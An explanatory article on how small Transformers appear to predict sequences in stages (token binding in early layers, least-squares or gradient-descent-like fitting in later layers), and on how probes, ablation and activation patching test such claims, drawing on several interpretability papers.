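# How small Transformers predict sequences in stages, and how such claims are tested

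## What does it mean for a Transformer to compute in stages?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes sequences. The autoregressive kind, which underlies most large language models, predicts each item from the items before it. Researchers also train much smaller Transformers, some with only two layers, on artificial sequences generated by a rule they chose, because they have some hope of working out how such a small network makes its predictions. Several groups have concluded that these networks predict in stages, with early layers gathering past items into something like a set of worked examples, and later layers fitting a rule to the examples or looking up an answer among them.

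In the sequence 8, 4, 2, each number is half the one before, so the next is 1. A suitably trained network can get close to 1 from these three numbers alone, without being given the rule. Finding out how it does this requires experiments, and is harder than it may appear, because a network can encode a quantity without using it and can reach the right answer by a method nobody thought of.

### The parts of the network

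A Transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In language, a token is a word or a piece of one; in synthetic experiments, it is usually a single symbol or vector of numbers. The sequence 8, 4, 2 has three tokens at three positions. The network converts each token into a vector, which is the starting value at that position of the residual stream, a running sum to which every later block adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each block reads from the stream through a linear projection, and what it adds stays there unless a later block removes it.

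Attention heads move information between positions. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position j, turns these scores into weights A(t, j) that add up to one, and forms the weighted average of the values:

r(t) = Σ A(t, j) · v(j)

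It then multiplies r(t) by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at t. Queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. The other kind of block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time, so it can transform what the vector there already contains but cannot bring in information from other positions. A layer normally consists of several heads in parallel followed by an MLP, though some of the networks in this literature have no MLPs.

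A causal mask limits the sum above to positions j ≤ t. At the position of 4, the network has access to 8 and 4 but not to 2, so it must predict 2 rather than copy it. The same is true at every position, so a single run produces a prediction at each one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the next-token loss, averaged over positions. For numerical sequences, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next item. For symbols, the network outputs a probability for each candidate, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next.

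A forward pass is one run of the network from input to prediction. The weights stay fixed after training, but predictions may still improve along the sequence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, point out that "in-context learning" has two meanings in the literature: performing a task from a few examples in the prompt, and the fall in loss at later tokens, which they measured by comparing the 500th token of a text with the 50th. The second meaning suits synthetic sequences better because the network's predictions improve as the sequence goes on.

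### Why layers impose an order

All the heads in a layer run in parallel on the same residual stream, so none can use another's output. Heads in the first layer can use only the token vectors and information about position, while heads in the second layer can also use anything the first layer added to the stream.

This limits what each layer can compute. Suppose a sequence contains A, then B, and much later A again, and the right prediction is B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one attention layer is too few because B and the second A initially share no information. The vector at B's position contains nothing about the A before it, so a head at the second A cannot find a match there. If a first-layer head has copied the first A into B's position, a second-layer head can find the match and retrieve B. Olsson and colleagues call the copying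 head a previous-token head and the matching head an induction head, and they found such pairs in two-layer attention-only networks but not in one-layer ones.

Elhage and colleagues worked out what shallower networks can do. A network with no layers can predict only from the present token, so its best strategy is to learn which tokens tend to follow each token in the training data. One layer of attention lets an earlier token, together with the present one, change the odds of the next. But with only one layer, the output of one head cannot affect where another head attends.

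A Transformer applies its layers in order, so it can compute in stages, but it doesn't have to. Because the residual stream is a sum, information can pass from the token vectors to the output while bypassing any layer, and two heads in different layers may work independently. The stream also carries information forward, which makes it hard to tell when a quantity was computed, since one present after the fifth layer may have been there since the first.

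### What it takes to continue 8, 4, 2

Suppose every training sequence follows the rule "next number = w × current number". If w were always ½, training could store ½ in the weights, and the network could multiply the latest number by it without using the earlier ones. When w varies from sequence to sequence, no single stored value works, so the network has to infer w from the context.

To predict the number after 2, the model needs to relate each earlier number to its successor, 8 to 4 and 4 to 2. At the start of the forward pass, no single vector contains both numbers in a pair. Token binding would bring them together by copying earlier observations into a later position. Later layers could then combine the pairs into an estimate of w, or something that serves the same purpose, and apply it to 2.

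The network could also reach 1 in other ways. A first-layer head could copy the 4 to the position of the 2, and the MLP could then compute 2 × 2 / 4 without using the 8. Or the network could take the differences, −4 and −2, halve the last one to get −1, and add that to 2. The correct answer is consistent with all of these methods, but it rules out some others. For example, a network that copied whatever followed the closest earlier number would answer 2, because 2 followed 4. Using only one pair also stops working well when the numbers are noisy or each item is a vector with many entries, because one pair then no longer determines the rule.

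### Data with a known best prediction

The vector version of this example is a linear dynamical system, in which the next state is a matrix times the current state, usually with some noise:

s(t+1) = W · s(t) + noise

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, drew a new random matrix W for every sequence, precisely so that no single matrix stored in the weights could minimise the loss. (Their matrices were orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths, so halving itself would not have occurred in their data.) The natural benchmark is least squares: find the matrix Φ that minimises the summed squared errors ‖s(t′+1) − Φ s(t′)‖² over the past, then apply it to the current state. With Gaussian noise and a fully visible state, this Φ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of W. Least squares makes no use of orthogonality, and a predictor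 that did could in principle do somewhat better, so "best possible" needs a little care here.

Markov chains are the counterpart for symbols. The next symbol depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, drew a fresh table for each sequence, mostly with two or three symbols, and made all possible rows of the table equally likely. The best estimate of the probability that symbol j follows symbol i is then

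(c + 1) / (N + k)

where c is the number of times j has followed i so far, N the number of times anything has followed i, and k the number of symbols. If there are three symbols and B has followed A on three occasions out of four, the estimate is 4/7 and not 3/4. The formula is exact only if the first symbol is uniformly random, which was not quite the case in the experiments, but the discrepancy becomes negligible as the context grows.

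When sequences come from a known process, researchers can compute the ideal prediction at every position and compare it with the network's output, which they can't do for ordinary text. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on a fixed collection of ten-state Markov chains and measured how far the outputs were from four different ideal predictors. Two of these estimate the frequencies of either single symbols or neighbouring pairs from the context. The other two use the same statistics to identify which training chain produced the sequence, and then predict using that chain's transition probabilities.

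Such a comparison covers only outputs, so agreement doesn't show which mechanism produced them. Gibson and colleagues trained networks that reach the optimal prediction for new chains by matching and counting. In a minimal model, they also showed that the kind of circuit these networks use for memorized chains can, with certain architectures, give the same prediction.

### Quantity, location, reader

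A stage is a step inside one forward pass. A researcher who claims that a network has one should say which quantity the network computes, where it is stored, and which later component reads it. In the running example, the claim might be that after the first layer, the residual stream at the position of 4 holds the pair (8, 4), and that a second-layer head at the position of 2 reads that pair when the network estimates w.

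The claim could be wrong about the quantity or the location. The vector at 4 might hold the ratio 4/8 without the pair itself, and the second-layer head might read that ratio. Or first-layer heads might copy both 8 and 4 into the position of 2, and the network might assemble its examples there.

The easiest mistake to miss is one about what reads the pair. The network also makes a prediction at the position of 4, where the right answer is 2, and that prediction requires exactly the pair (8, 4). So the pair could be where the claim says it is and be used for that prediction, yet play no part in predicting 1.

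### Stages of computation and phases of training

Papers in this area also use "stage" to mean a period of training. Edelman and colleagues report that their networks pass through three such stages. The networks first predict a uniform distribution, then use the frequencies of single symbols, then use the frequencies of pairs. Many weight updates separate these periods, and "phase" is a better word for them. The finished network does not begin each forward pass with a uniform guess and refine it.

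The network's forward pass works differently in each phase. Gibson and colleagues found that in the single-symbol phase, the first attention layer averages almost evenly over the whole sequence and the first MLP turns that average into a prediction. When the network changes to counting pairs, the first attention layer concentrates on the previous symbol, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The first layer therefore has a different function in the later algorithm, which is more than the earlier algorithm with a step added.

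A Transformer also doesn't have to learn its stages in the order it computes them. In a heavily simplified version of their network, Gibson and colleagues calculated that the second layer's matching at first strengthens faster than the first layer's previous-symbol attention, even though the matching depends on that attention to work properly.

Training curves are indirect evidence about stages. Across dozens of models, Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in the same narrow window of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. They classed this evidence as correlational. Their causal evidence for small networks came from interventions on the heads.

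### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a linear readout trained on a network's internal activations to recover some quantity. Success shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, therefore class probing as evidence of association only. A probe can also mislead researchers about what the network has computed. If each number in every sequence is half the one before, a probe at the position of 4 will recover the previous number perfectly even if the network has not copied it there, because the previous number is always twice the current one. Varying the rule between sequences removes this particular problem.

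Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to see how much worse the prediction gets. A large effect shows that the prediction depends on the component for the inputs tested, but not which quantity the component carried. A small effect is also ambiguous, because other components can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads that become active when another head fails. In one case it cites, these heads replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

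Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one that the network produced on a different input. Suppose we think a vector holds the multiplier. We can record it while the network processes 1, 3, 9 and insert it into the run on 8, 4, 2, where the prediction should move from 1 to 6. (Because the expected result is derived from a proposed algorithm, this patch is an interchange intervention.) A prediction of 6 is good evidence that the vector affects the prediction in the proposed way. It does not rule out other carriers of the same information, and it applies only to the kinds of sequence tested. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the direction of the patch determines what it tests. Inserting an activation from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether the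 original activation was necessary.

Gibson and colleagues needed all three tools to test one stage. In networks that had memorized their training chains, they proposed that the second attention layer produces a task vector, an internal summary of which chain generated the sequence, and that the second MLP combines it with the current symbol. When they replaced that attention layer's output on a sequence from chain A with its output on a sequence from chain B, the network predicted according to B's transition table. This supports the proposed location of the task vector, but the result would have been the same if the vector held raw pair counts. A linear decoding analysis provided evidence against pair counts by showing that the vectors represented the probabilities of the candidate chains. To test the second MLP's role, they used ablation, replacing the signal on one connection at a time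 with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed.

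## How do early layers turn a sequence into a set of examples?

The simplest form of token binding needs only one first-layer head. Given the sequence 8, 4, 2, this head copies each number one place to the right. The position of 4 then also holds 8, and the position of 2 also holds 4, so the residual stream contains two examples of the rule, 8→4 and 4→2. The internal dataset is the collection of such input-target pairs across the positions of the context.

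### Copying one place to the right

At each position, the query of a previous-token head has to match the key one place back better than any other key. The head can do this using position alone, whatever the numbers in the sequence are. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results, so a key with a moderately higher score gets nearly all of the weight. If the score for position 49 is 10 higher than all the others, a head at position 50 gives it more than 99.7% of its attention. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, so it copies the value at position 49 almost exactly.

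The head's output matrix must write this copy into directions of the residual stream that the current token does not occupy, so binding the two tokens takes up extra dimensions. If the copy shared the current token's directions, the stream at the second position would hold only the sum 8 + 4 = 12, and no later layer could recover the pair.

The first position has no predecessor, so a sequence of t items yields t − 1 pairs. The last position holds the example 4→2, and its own number, 2, is also the input to which the network must apply the rule. The induction-head circuit begins with the same copying step but uses the pairs to look up an answer rather than to fit a rule.

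### Three families of sequences

The most detailed evidence that trained networks do this comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who generated sequences from

h(t+1) = W · f(h(t)) + noise

s(t) = C · h(t) + noise

Here h is the state of the system and s is the observation that the network receives. In the first family of tasks, f and C leave their inputs unchanged, so the system is linear and its whole state is visible. In the second, the system is still linear, but C compresses a state of 15 numbers into an observation of 5. In the third, the state is fully visible again, and f is a small random neural network. W and C were redrawn for every sequence. The paper does not list f as redrawn, so it seems to have stayed fixed, which would let a network store it in its weights.

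Their standard Transformers had seven layers, each with four softmax attention heads and an MLP, and learned from sequences of 50 observations with a squared-error loss. Each token held a single observation, so any pairing had to come from the network. (For some simplified networks, which they used to study the fitting stage, they supplied the pairs ready-made. Those results can't count as evidence of binding.)

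### Evidence from the first layer

On fully visible linear systems, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear probes on the output of the first attention layer at position 50. The probes recovered observation 49 almost perfectly, but their error rose quickly for earlier observations. Because W differed between sequences, the probes could not have computed observation 49 from observation 50 alone, so attention must have brought it to position 50.

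They also averaged the first layer's attention weights over 2,048 sequences. Almost all the weight was on the current position and the one before it. Because attention weights are never negative, an average near zero at the other positions means that the weight there was near zero in almost every sequence. Only the split between the current and previous positions could vary much between sequences. A third measurement, the gradient of the first layer's output with respect to each input, also showed high sensitivity to those two positions.

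The fourth piece of evidence comes from replacing softmax attention with linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. This makes it harder to select one position sharply. Von Oswald and colleagues took trained networks and replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate its outputs. The replacement worked well from the second layer onwards, provided the observations had enough dimensions. It did not work well for the first layer, as one would expect if that layer makes near-exact copies.

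Architecture also matters. Binding was weaker and less clear in two-layer networks where both layers used a special form of attention that solves a least-squares problem outright. These networks generally did worse than hybrids with an ordinary softmax layer first. That fits the idea that softmax layers are good at binding and that binding helps, though the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

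The probes and attention maps are correlational, since they only describe what the first layer gathers. The gradients measure a causal effect, but only that of the inputs on the first layer's output. Replacing the layer intervenes on the network and shows that accurate prediction depends on something the softmax does there. But the replacement changes everything the layer writes at every position, so it can't show that prediction depends on the bound pairs in particular.

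A direct test would change one half of one pair, which none of the four measurements does. Suppose we patch the position of 4 so that its copied predecessor is 2 instead of 8, and change nothing else. The internal dataset is then 2→4 and 4→2. A network that fits a multiplier by least squares should estimate (2·4 + 4·2) / (2² + 4²) = 0.8, and its prediction at the last position should move from 1 to 1.6.

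### When one observation is not enough

Pairs of neighbours are sufficient only if each observation reveals the whole state. Imagine a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle θ at each step, with only its horizontal coordinate x visible. The same x occurs once on the upper half of the circle and once on the lower half, and the point is moving left in one case and right in the other. Two successive coordinates resolve the ambiguity, because

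x(t+1) = 2 cos θ · x(t) − x(t−1)

An example of this rule has two inputs and one target, so the network has to bind three observations and not two.

von Oswald and colleagues derived the general requirement for linear systems. Stack the last k observations into one long vector z. Without noise, z is a fixed matrix times the state at the start of the window. If z has at least as many entries as the state, that matrix can normally be inverted, so z determines the state, and the next observation is a linear function of z. Least squares can learn this function from the context without ever recovering W or C. The condition is

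k × (size of observation) ≥ (size of state)

When each observation has 5 numbers and the state has 15, an example needs at least three past observations (k ≥ 3) plus the target, so at least four in total. With noise, the best prediction is still linear in the past observations, but older ones can add useful information, so a longer window may help.

Probes also indicate that the first layer copies earlier observations forward. In networks trained on partly visible systems, observations 46 to 49 could be read linearly from the first layer's output at position 50. In networks trained on fully visible systems, only observation 49 could. The copies became clearer as von Oswald and colleagues widened the residual stream from 5 to 80 dimensions. Storing five observations of five numbers each without loss takes 25 dimensions, so the narrowest networks could not have stored them all.

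The number of heads may also have limited the window. If attention depends only on position, each head outputs one fixed weighted average of the observations, so four heads output at most four independent averages. The residual connection carries the current observation, which raises the maximum to five. The probes recovered a window of five observations, although the match could be a coincidence.

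Researchers who study dynamical systems call such a window of past measurements a delay embedding. Takens' theorem justifies its use for nonlinear systems. If the attractor, the set of states into which a system settles, has dimension d, then 2d + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are generally enough to tell those states apart, though fewer may suffice.

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied delay embedding in Transformers with one layer and one head. One of their systems was a pair of masses joined by springs, whose state consists of two displacements and two velocities. When they supplied both displacements at three successive times, the network recovered both vibration frequencies, 4.1 and 9.5 Hz. When they supplied the displacement of only one mass, the network failed with three observations and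 succeeded with four, the minimum under the counting condition above for a state of four numbers.

They then tested the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with a position and a velocity. When both were visible, an MLP given only the present state did about as well as a Transformer given five past states. When only the position was visible, the MLP's mean squared error was about 0.025, compared with about 0.00002 for the best Transformer. Without information about the order of the observations, attention became a nearly uniform average over the window and the error was about 85 times higher. Order information brought no consistent benefit on their other nonlinear systems, so the 85-fold gap shouldn't be generalized.

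A window can also contain enough information while the network's internal vector is too small to hold it. Duthé and colleagues gave five measurements of a reaction-diffusion equation to networks whose internal vectors had either two or three dimensions. The equation's long-run behaviour is two-dimensional, but the networks with three dimensions had lower errors. Those with two performed erratically, and the one the researchers examined in detail squeezed the states into a thick curve.

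The researchers fixed the length of the input window for all of these networks. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, tested whether a network adapts its use of history to an unfamiliar system. They trained two-layer networks, with one head per layer, on a single variable from one system and tested them on a single variable from another, Lorenz-96, whose number of variables they varied from 3 to 25. For each version, they looked for the number of past values at which a simple Markov model, fitted to the test system, best matched the Transformer's predictions. This number rose roughly in line with the dimension of the attractor, even though the input was always a single series.

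The effective dimension of the attention patterns also rose. Both results are correlational. They suggest that the predictions draw on longer histories when the system is more complicated, but they do not show that the first layer contains a bound window or that the second layer reads one.

### What a single head cannot do alone

In the circle example, x(t−1) enters the prediction with a minus sign. Attention weights are positive, and this restricts what one head can compute by itself. Duthé and colleagues isolated the problem by removing the MLP and the residual connection from their one-layer network. With two past values, its prediction becomes

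prediction = w · (a · x(t) + b · x(t−1)) + constant

where a and b are the attention weights, both positive, with a + b = 1. The number w may be negative, but it multiplies both terms, so the coefficients of x(t) and x(t−1) always have the same sign.

This network was tested on a lightly damped mass on a spring, measured 25 times a second. With a stiff spring, the mass vibrated at 7.12 Hz. The correct coefficients were −0.44 and −0.98, and the network reproduced the motion by using a negative w. A softer spring lowered the frequency to 3.56 Hz and changed the coefficients to roughly 1.2 and −0.98. The network's output still oscillated, but its spectrum had no clear peak at the true frequency.

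The failure also occurs in common cases. In the circle formula, 2 cos θ is positive whenever the point moves less than a quarter-turn per step, so any undamped oscillation measured more than four times per cycle needs coefficients of opposite sign. Continuing 8, 4, 2 by halving the last difference also needs them, because the next value is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4.

A second head removes the restriction. Duthé and colleagues trained a two-head version on the softer spring, and its heads had output weights of 1.087 and −1.244, so the network subtracted one average from the other. By the same algebra, restoring the residual connection would help, since it adds a separate multiple of x(t). Duthé and colleagues therefore present the restriction as a limitation of a very bare network, with one head and no residual connection.

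This result does not rule out token binding. Copying needs one attention weight near 1 and the rest near 0, which a softmax can provide, and later components can do any subtraction. If anything, the result gives a reason for dividing the work between layers, because a head may be good at collecting the numbers for a prediction even if it is poorly suited to computing the prediction itself.

### Features for nonlinear rules

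If the rule is nonlinear, the network has to transform the observations as well as pair them before it can use least squares. Suppose each number is w times the square of the previous one. With w = 2, the sequence might begin 1, 2, 8. The raw pairs 1→2 and 2→8 have ratios of 2 and 4, so no single multiplier fits both. If the network squares the inputs first, the pairs become 1→2 and 4→8, and both give w = 2. The next number is then 2 × 8² = 128.

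An MLP can do the squaring because squaring needs only the number already at that position. In the nonlinear family of von Oswald and colleagues, f(h(t)) takes the place of the square, and least squares can estimate W from pairs of f(h(t−1)) and h(t). They trained probes to recover f(h) for both the current and the preceding state from the outputs of the MLPs, and found that decoding improved during training, particularly in early layers.

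In their account, the early MLPs compute these features before a binding step. The evidence for this order is less clear than the evidence for the features. In each block of a standard Transformer, attention comes before the MLP, and their gradient analysis indicates that in nonlinear tasks the first layer already combines the current observation with several earlier ones. So the network could instead copy the raw observation first and transform it afterwards. Either order gives the same pairs, so we can't determine which step came first by using a probe to find both features at one position.

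Some designers have built this order into the architecture. *Time-Delayed Transformers for Data-Driven Modeling of Low-Dimensional Dynamics* (2026) describes a one-layer network with its feedforward block before its single attention head. This shows that the arrangement can work, but not whether training produces it in an ordinary Transformer.

### False pairs

A head that always copies the previous item creates false pairs when neighbouring items are unrelated. Von Oswald and colleagues took networks trained on continuous sequences and, without further training, gave them worked examples in the few-shot format x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, … Each y was W times its x, but every new x was random. Binding each item to the one before it gives correct pairs such as x₁→y₁ and false pairs such as y₁→x₂, so a prompt with n examples produces n correct pairs and n − 1 false ones.

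Suppose the task is to halve a number and the prompt is 8, 4, 6, 3, 10, so the answer should be 5. Least squares on the correct pairs, 8→4 and 6→3, gives a multiplier of 0.5. Including the incorrect pairs 4→6 and 3→10 raises the multiplier to 104/125, or about 0.83, and the prediction from 5 to about 8.3.

Adding more examples doesn't remove the error caused by the false pairs. In the experiments, the inputs were random vectors with mean zero, and W preserved lengths. The contributions of the false pairs therefore have no consistent direction and cancel out on average, but these pairs still double the amount of input over which least squares spreads its estimate. With many examples and little regularisation, the fitted matrix approaches W/2, so the predictions have the right direction but half the right length.

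The networks' error rose briefly as the prompt grew, then fell. Ordinary least squares, run on the same mixture of correct and false pairs, produced a similar curve, including the early rise. This is probably because a few pairs in many dimensions are easy to fit almost exactly, so each false pair distorts the estimate until there are enough pairs for the errors to average out. Large language models sometimes show an early rise too, and von Oswald and colleagues suggest false pairs as one cause.

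This is better evidence than a good match on the training task, because the binding account implies a specific error in a format the networks had never trained on. But it still only compares outputs, so it supports the claim that the networks learn from all neighbouring pairs but does not show where they store those pairs.

von Oswald and colleagues also tried to reduce the error by inserting a separator between examples, so that y₁ no longer stood next to x₂. They kept the network's weights fixed and tuned only the separator's vector, and performance improved considerably. A tuned prefix of 20 further tokens improved the earliest predictions again. Breaking up the false pairs would explain the benefit of the separator, but the tuning optimised its vector for the regression task, so it may have helped in other ways as well. Removing only the copy of y₁ from the position of x₂, in a prompt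 without separators, would test the explanation more cleanly.

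## How do later layers fit a predictor to those examples?

With the pairs 8→4 and 4→2 in the residual stream, predicting the next number is a small regression problem. The network needs a multiplier w for which 8w is close to 4 and 4w is close to 2, and it must then multiply 2 by w. The error of any given multiplier is

L(w) = ½(4 − 8w)² + ½(2 − 4w)²

Least squares chooses w = 0.5, the value that minimises L. Gradient descent approaches the same value in steps. Each step computes the gradient of L, which gives the direction and steepness of L's rise, and moves w the opposite way by the gradient times a step size. Here the gradient is 80w − 40, where 80 is the sum of the squared inputs (8² + 4²) and 40 is the sum of each input times its target (8·4 + 4·2).

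Suppose w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01. The gradient is −40, so the first step raises w to 0.4, and the prediction is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. There the gradient is −8, so the second step raises w to 0.48, and the prediction is 0.96. Each step removes 80% of the remaining error, so the prediction approaches 1.

### One layer, one gradient step

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single head of linear attention can take the first of these steps. Their Proposition 1 assumes that token binding has already happened, so the position of 4 holds the pair (8, 4) and the position of 2 holds (4, 2). The head's query is the current number at the last position, 2. Its keys are the inputs of the pairs, 8 and 4, and its values are the targets, 4 and 2. Its attention weights are the raw products 2·8 = 16 and 2·4 = 8. With the step size built into its output matrix, the head produces

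0.01 · (4·16 + 2·8) = 0.01 · (4·8 + 2·4) · 2 = 0.8

Attention computes the expression on the left. The middle expression is the gradient-descent multiplier, 0.4, times 2. The two are equal because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, and the general proof uses the same regrouping.

For vectors, w becomes a matrix Φ with a starting value Φ₀. One gradient step on the squared error over past pairs changes the prediction for the current state s(t) from Φ₀ s(t) to

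Φ₀ s(t) + η Σ [s(j) − Φ₀ s(j−1)] · (s(j−1) · s(t))

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the past pairs. The last factor is the dot product of a key and the query. The square bracket is the starting matrix's error on one pair. It is a linear function of that pair, so the value matrix can compute it. Both Φ₀ and η are constants that training stores in the weights.

Because of the regrouping, no vector has to hold the multiplier. The head computes 16 and 8, then 0.8, and the multiplier, 0.4, never appears. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradient descent updates parameters, whereas a Transformer maps data to data. A researcher who wanted to patch the estimated multiplier in a network like this would not find it at any position, even though the network's predictions would exactly match those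 of a fitted multiplier.

### Dividing by 80 without division

A second layer could take the second step if it had the errors from the first. With w = 0.4, the errors are 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 for the first pair and 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 for the second. The same attention sum gives 0.01 · (0.8·8 + 0.4·4) · 2 = 0.16, which raises the prediction from 0.8 to 0.96.

Because of the causal mask, the position of 4 cannot use the pair 4→2, so one gradient step there uses only 8→4 and gives a multiplier of 0.32. Earlier positions therefore make their corrections with different multipliers from the one the last position needs. Von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking copies of the Proposition 1 layer produces a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

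Their Proposition 2 avoids the problem by changing the input instead of the multiplier. The least-squares prediction is (40/80) × 2, which is also 40 × (2/80). If earlier layers could replace the query 2 with 2/80 = 0.025, a final attention layer with step size 1 would output (4·8 + 2·4) × 0.025 = 1. So those layers only have to divide 2 by 80. Attention adds and multiplies, so it has to approach the quotient by repeated correction:

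new x = x + 0.01 · (2 − 80x)

Starting from 0.02, this gives 0.024, then 0.0248, and so on, approaching 0.025. A linear attention head can compute 80x by using the past inputs as both keys and values, because 8·(8x) + 4·(4x) = 80x. The mask doesn't interfere with this calculation, because earlier positions contribute only those raw inputs, which don't change from layer to layer.

With vectors, the 80 becomes a matrix, the sum of s(j)s(j)ᵀ over the past inputs, and dividing by it becomes multiplying by its inverse. Von Oswald and colleagues first add a small multiple of the identity matrix. This regularisation ensures that the inverse exists, limits the size of its entries, and pulls the fitted Φ towards zero. Multiplying an input by the inverse gives the preconditioned input. In Proposition 2, each layer improves an approximation to the preconditioned input, and a last layer uses it to take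 one gradient step. The prediction therefore approaches that of regularised least squares as the number of layers grows.

Preconditioning is useful because gradient descent otherwise uses the same step size in every direction. Suppose the past inputs have a sum of squares of 80 in one direction and 1 in another. With a step size of 0.01, each step removes 80% of the error in the first direction but only 1% in the second. A step size above 0.025 would make the error in the first direction diverge. The ratio of the largest to the smallest of these sums, 80 here, is called the condition number.

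The simplest form of Proposition 2 converges no faster than gradient descent. Multiplying 0.02, 0.024 and 0.0248 by 40 gives 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, exactly the predictions of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore include a version, known as Chebyshev iteration, that also uses the difference between the last two approximations and can converge faster.

### A layer that solves the problem outright

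The same researchers also designed the mesa-layer, an attention layer that needs no iteration across layers. At every position, it finds the matrix that best maps all keys so far to their values, with regularisation, and applies that matrix to the query. Without regularisation, on 8, 4, 2 it would keep the two running totals, 40 and 80, and return 40/80 × 2 = 1. With vectors, the layer has to update an inverse matrix at each position. Each new pair changes that inverse in a simple way, so the update takes only a few extra multiplications.

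The mesa-layer's solver is built in by design, so its success cannot show that training produces a solver in an ordinary network. It can still serve as a benchmark. If ordinary Transformers approximate least squares layer by layer, a network with a mesa-layer should do at least as well with fewer layers. As expected, a two-layer hybrid, with softmax attention first and a mesa-layer second, had the lowest error of all the models in the study, and deeper softmax networks came closer to that error.

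The original layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which made training slow. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the running inverse with conjugate gradients, an iterative solver whose main operation has the same form as linear attention and can run in parallel. Its language models, with up to a billion parameters, predicted text better than other recent recurrent networks of the same size but were still worse than Transformers at recalling items from the context. So a built-in least-squares solver can be useful for modeling language.

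### Evidence from trained networks

The best-understood cases are networks made only of linear attention, which von Oswald and colleagues trained on fully visible linear systems with the pairs already supplied. In one-layer networks, training reduced the error to that of a single gradient step with the best possible step size and starting matrix, but no further. The trained weight matrices had the block pattern of Proposition 1, and averaging them equally with the idealised matrices hardly changed the error.

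This is close to a complete account of a trained network, since one such layer has few other places where computation could happen. But it covers very little, because a single linear attention layer can only form sums of products of a query, a key and a value, and one gradient step is an obvious way to use them.

Six-layer networks are harder to interpret. Their matrices again fell into blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix. By keeping one average number per block, von Oswald and colleagues reduced each head from 3,200 parameters to 16, and blending the compressed weights with the trained ones barely reduced performance. A multiple of the identity treats every direction of the state alike, so these networks apply the same general procedure to whatever data the context contains. But the researchers could not match the compressed expression exactly to Proposition 2, so they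 used linear probes instead.

One set of probes was trained to recover the next observation from each layer, and another to recover the preconditioned input. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts. The first result is weak evidence for the proposed algorithm, because it would hold in any network that builds up its prediction gradually. The second is more specific to the algorithm, because a network that averaged similar examples would not need the preconditioned input. Neither result shows that later layers use the quantity the probes recovered.

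The six-layer network's error closely matched that of six steps of the construction in Proposition 2. The researchers had tuned the construction's few settings only to make it predict as well as possible, so the match doesn't come from fitting the construction to the network. The network's error came close to that of a single mesa-layer but remained higher.

Standard Transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and one observation per token, gave similar results. The probes improved with depth in the same way. As context length grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the construction. For partly visible and nonlinear systems, the construction matched the networks only when it received a window of past observations or the true nonlinear features. This fits the account of binding and feature-building in early layers.

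Softmax attention can do this when its scores are small, even though its weights are positive and add up to one. The exponential of a small score x is approximately 1 + x, so each weight is roughly a constant plus a small part proportional to the score. Other heads or the residual connection can cancel the constant. The earlier finding that linear attention could replace softmax from the second layer onwards suggests that the scores in trained networks are roughly this small.

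The step counts should be interpreted with some caution. If the first layer of a three-layer Transformer binds tokens, only two attention layers remain for fitting, so a match with three steps can't mean that each layer performs one step. Two different methods that approach least squares at a similar rate will also have similar error curves. The study did not test whether swapping one stored pair for another changes the prediction as refitting would.

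### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Gradient descent is a first-order method, which means that it uses only the gradient. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which is how quickly the gradient itself changes with w. In the running example the curvature is 80. The iterative form of Newton's method estimates 1/80 by multiplication and subtraction alone:

new M = 2M − 80M²

and predicts 40 × M × 2. The table compares the two methods when both start with a prediction of 0.8.

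| Further steps | Gradient descent | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.9984 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | 0.999997 |

Gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 0.2 at each step, while Newton's method squares it. Starting from an error of 0.2, both methods reach 0.04 after one step. After two, gradient descent reaches 0.008 and Newton's method reaches 0.0016. Because the errors match after the first step, the two methods are hard to tell apart in shallow networks.

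In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues compared Newton's method and gradient descent with a deeper network. They trained a standard 12-layer softmax Transformer on prompts of up to 40 input-target pairs. Each input was a vector of 20 numbers, and each target was a noiseless linear function of it. They then froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer to get a prediction from it. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton or gradient steps that gave the most similar errors.

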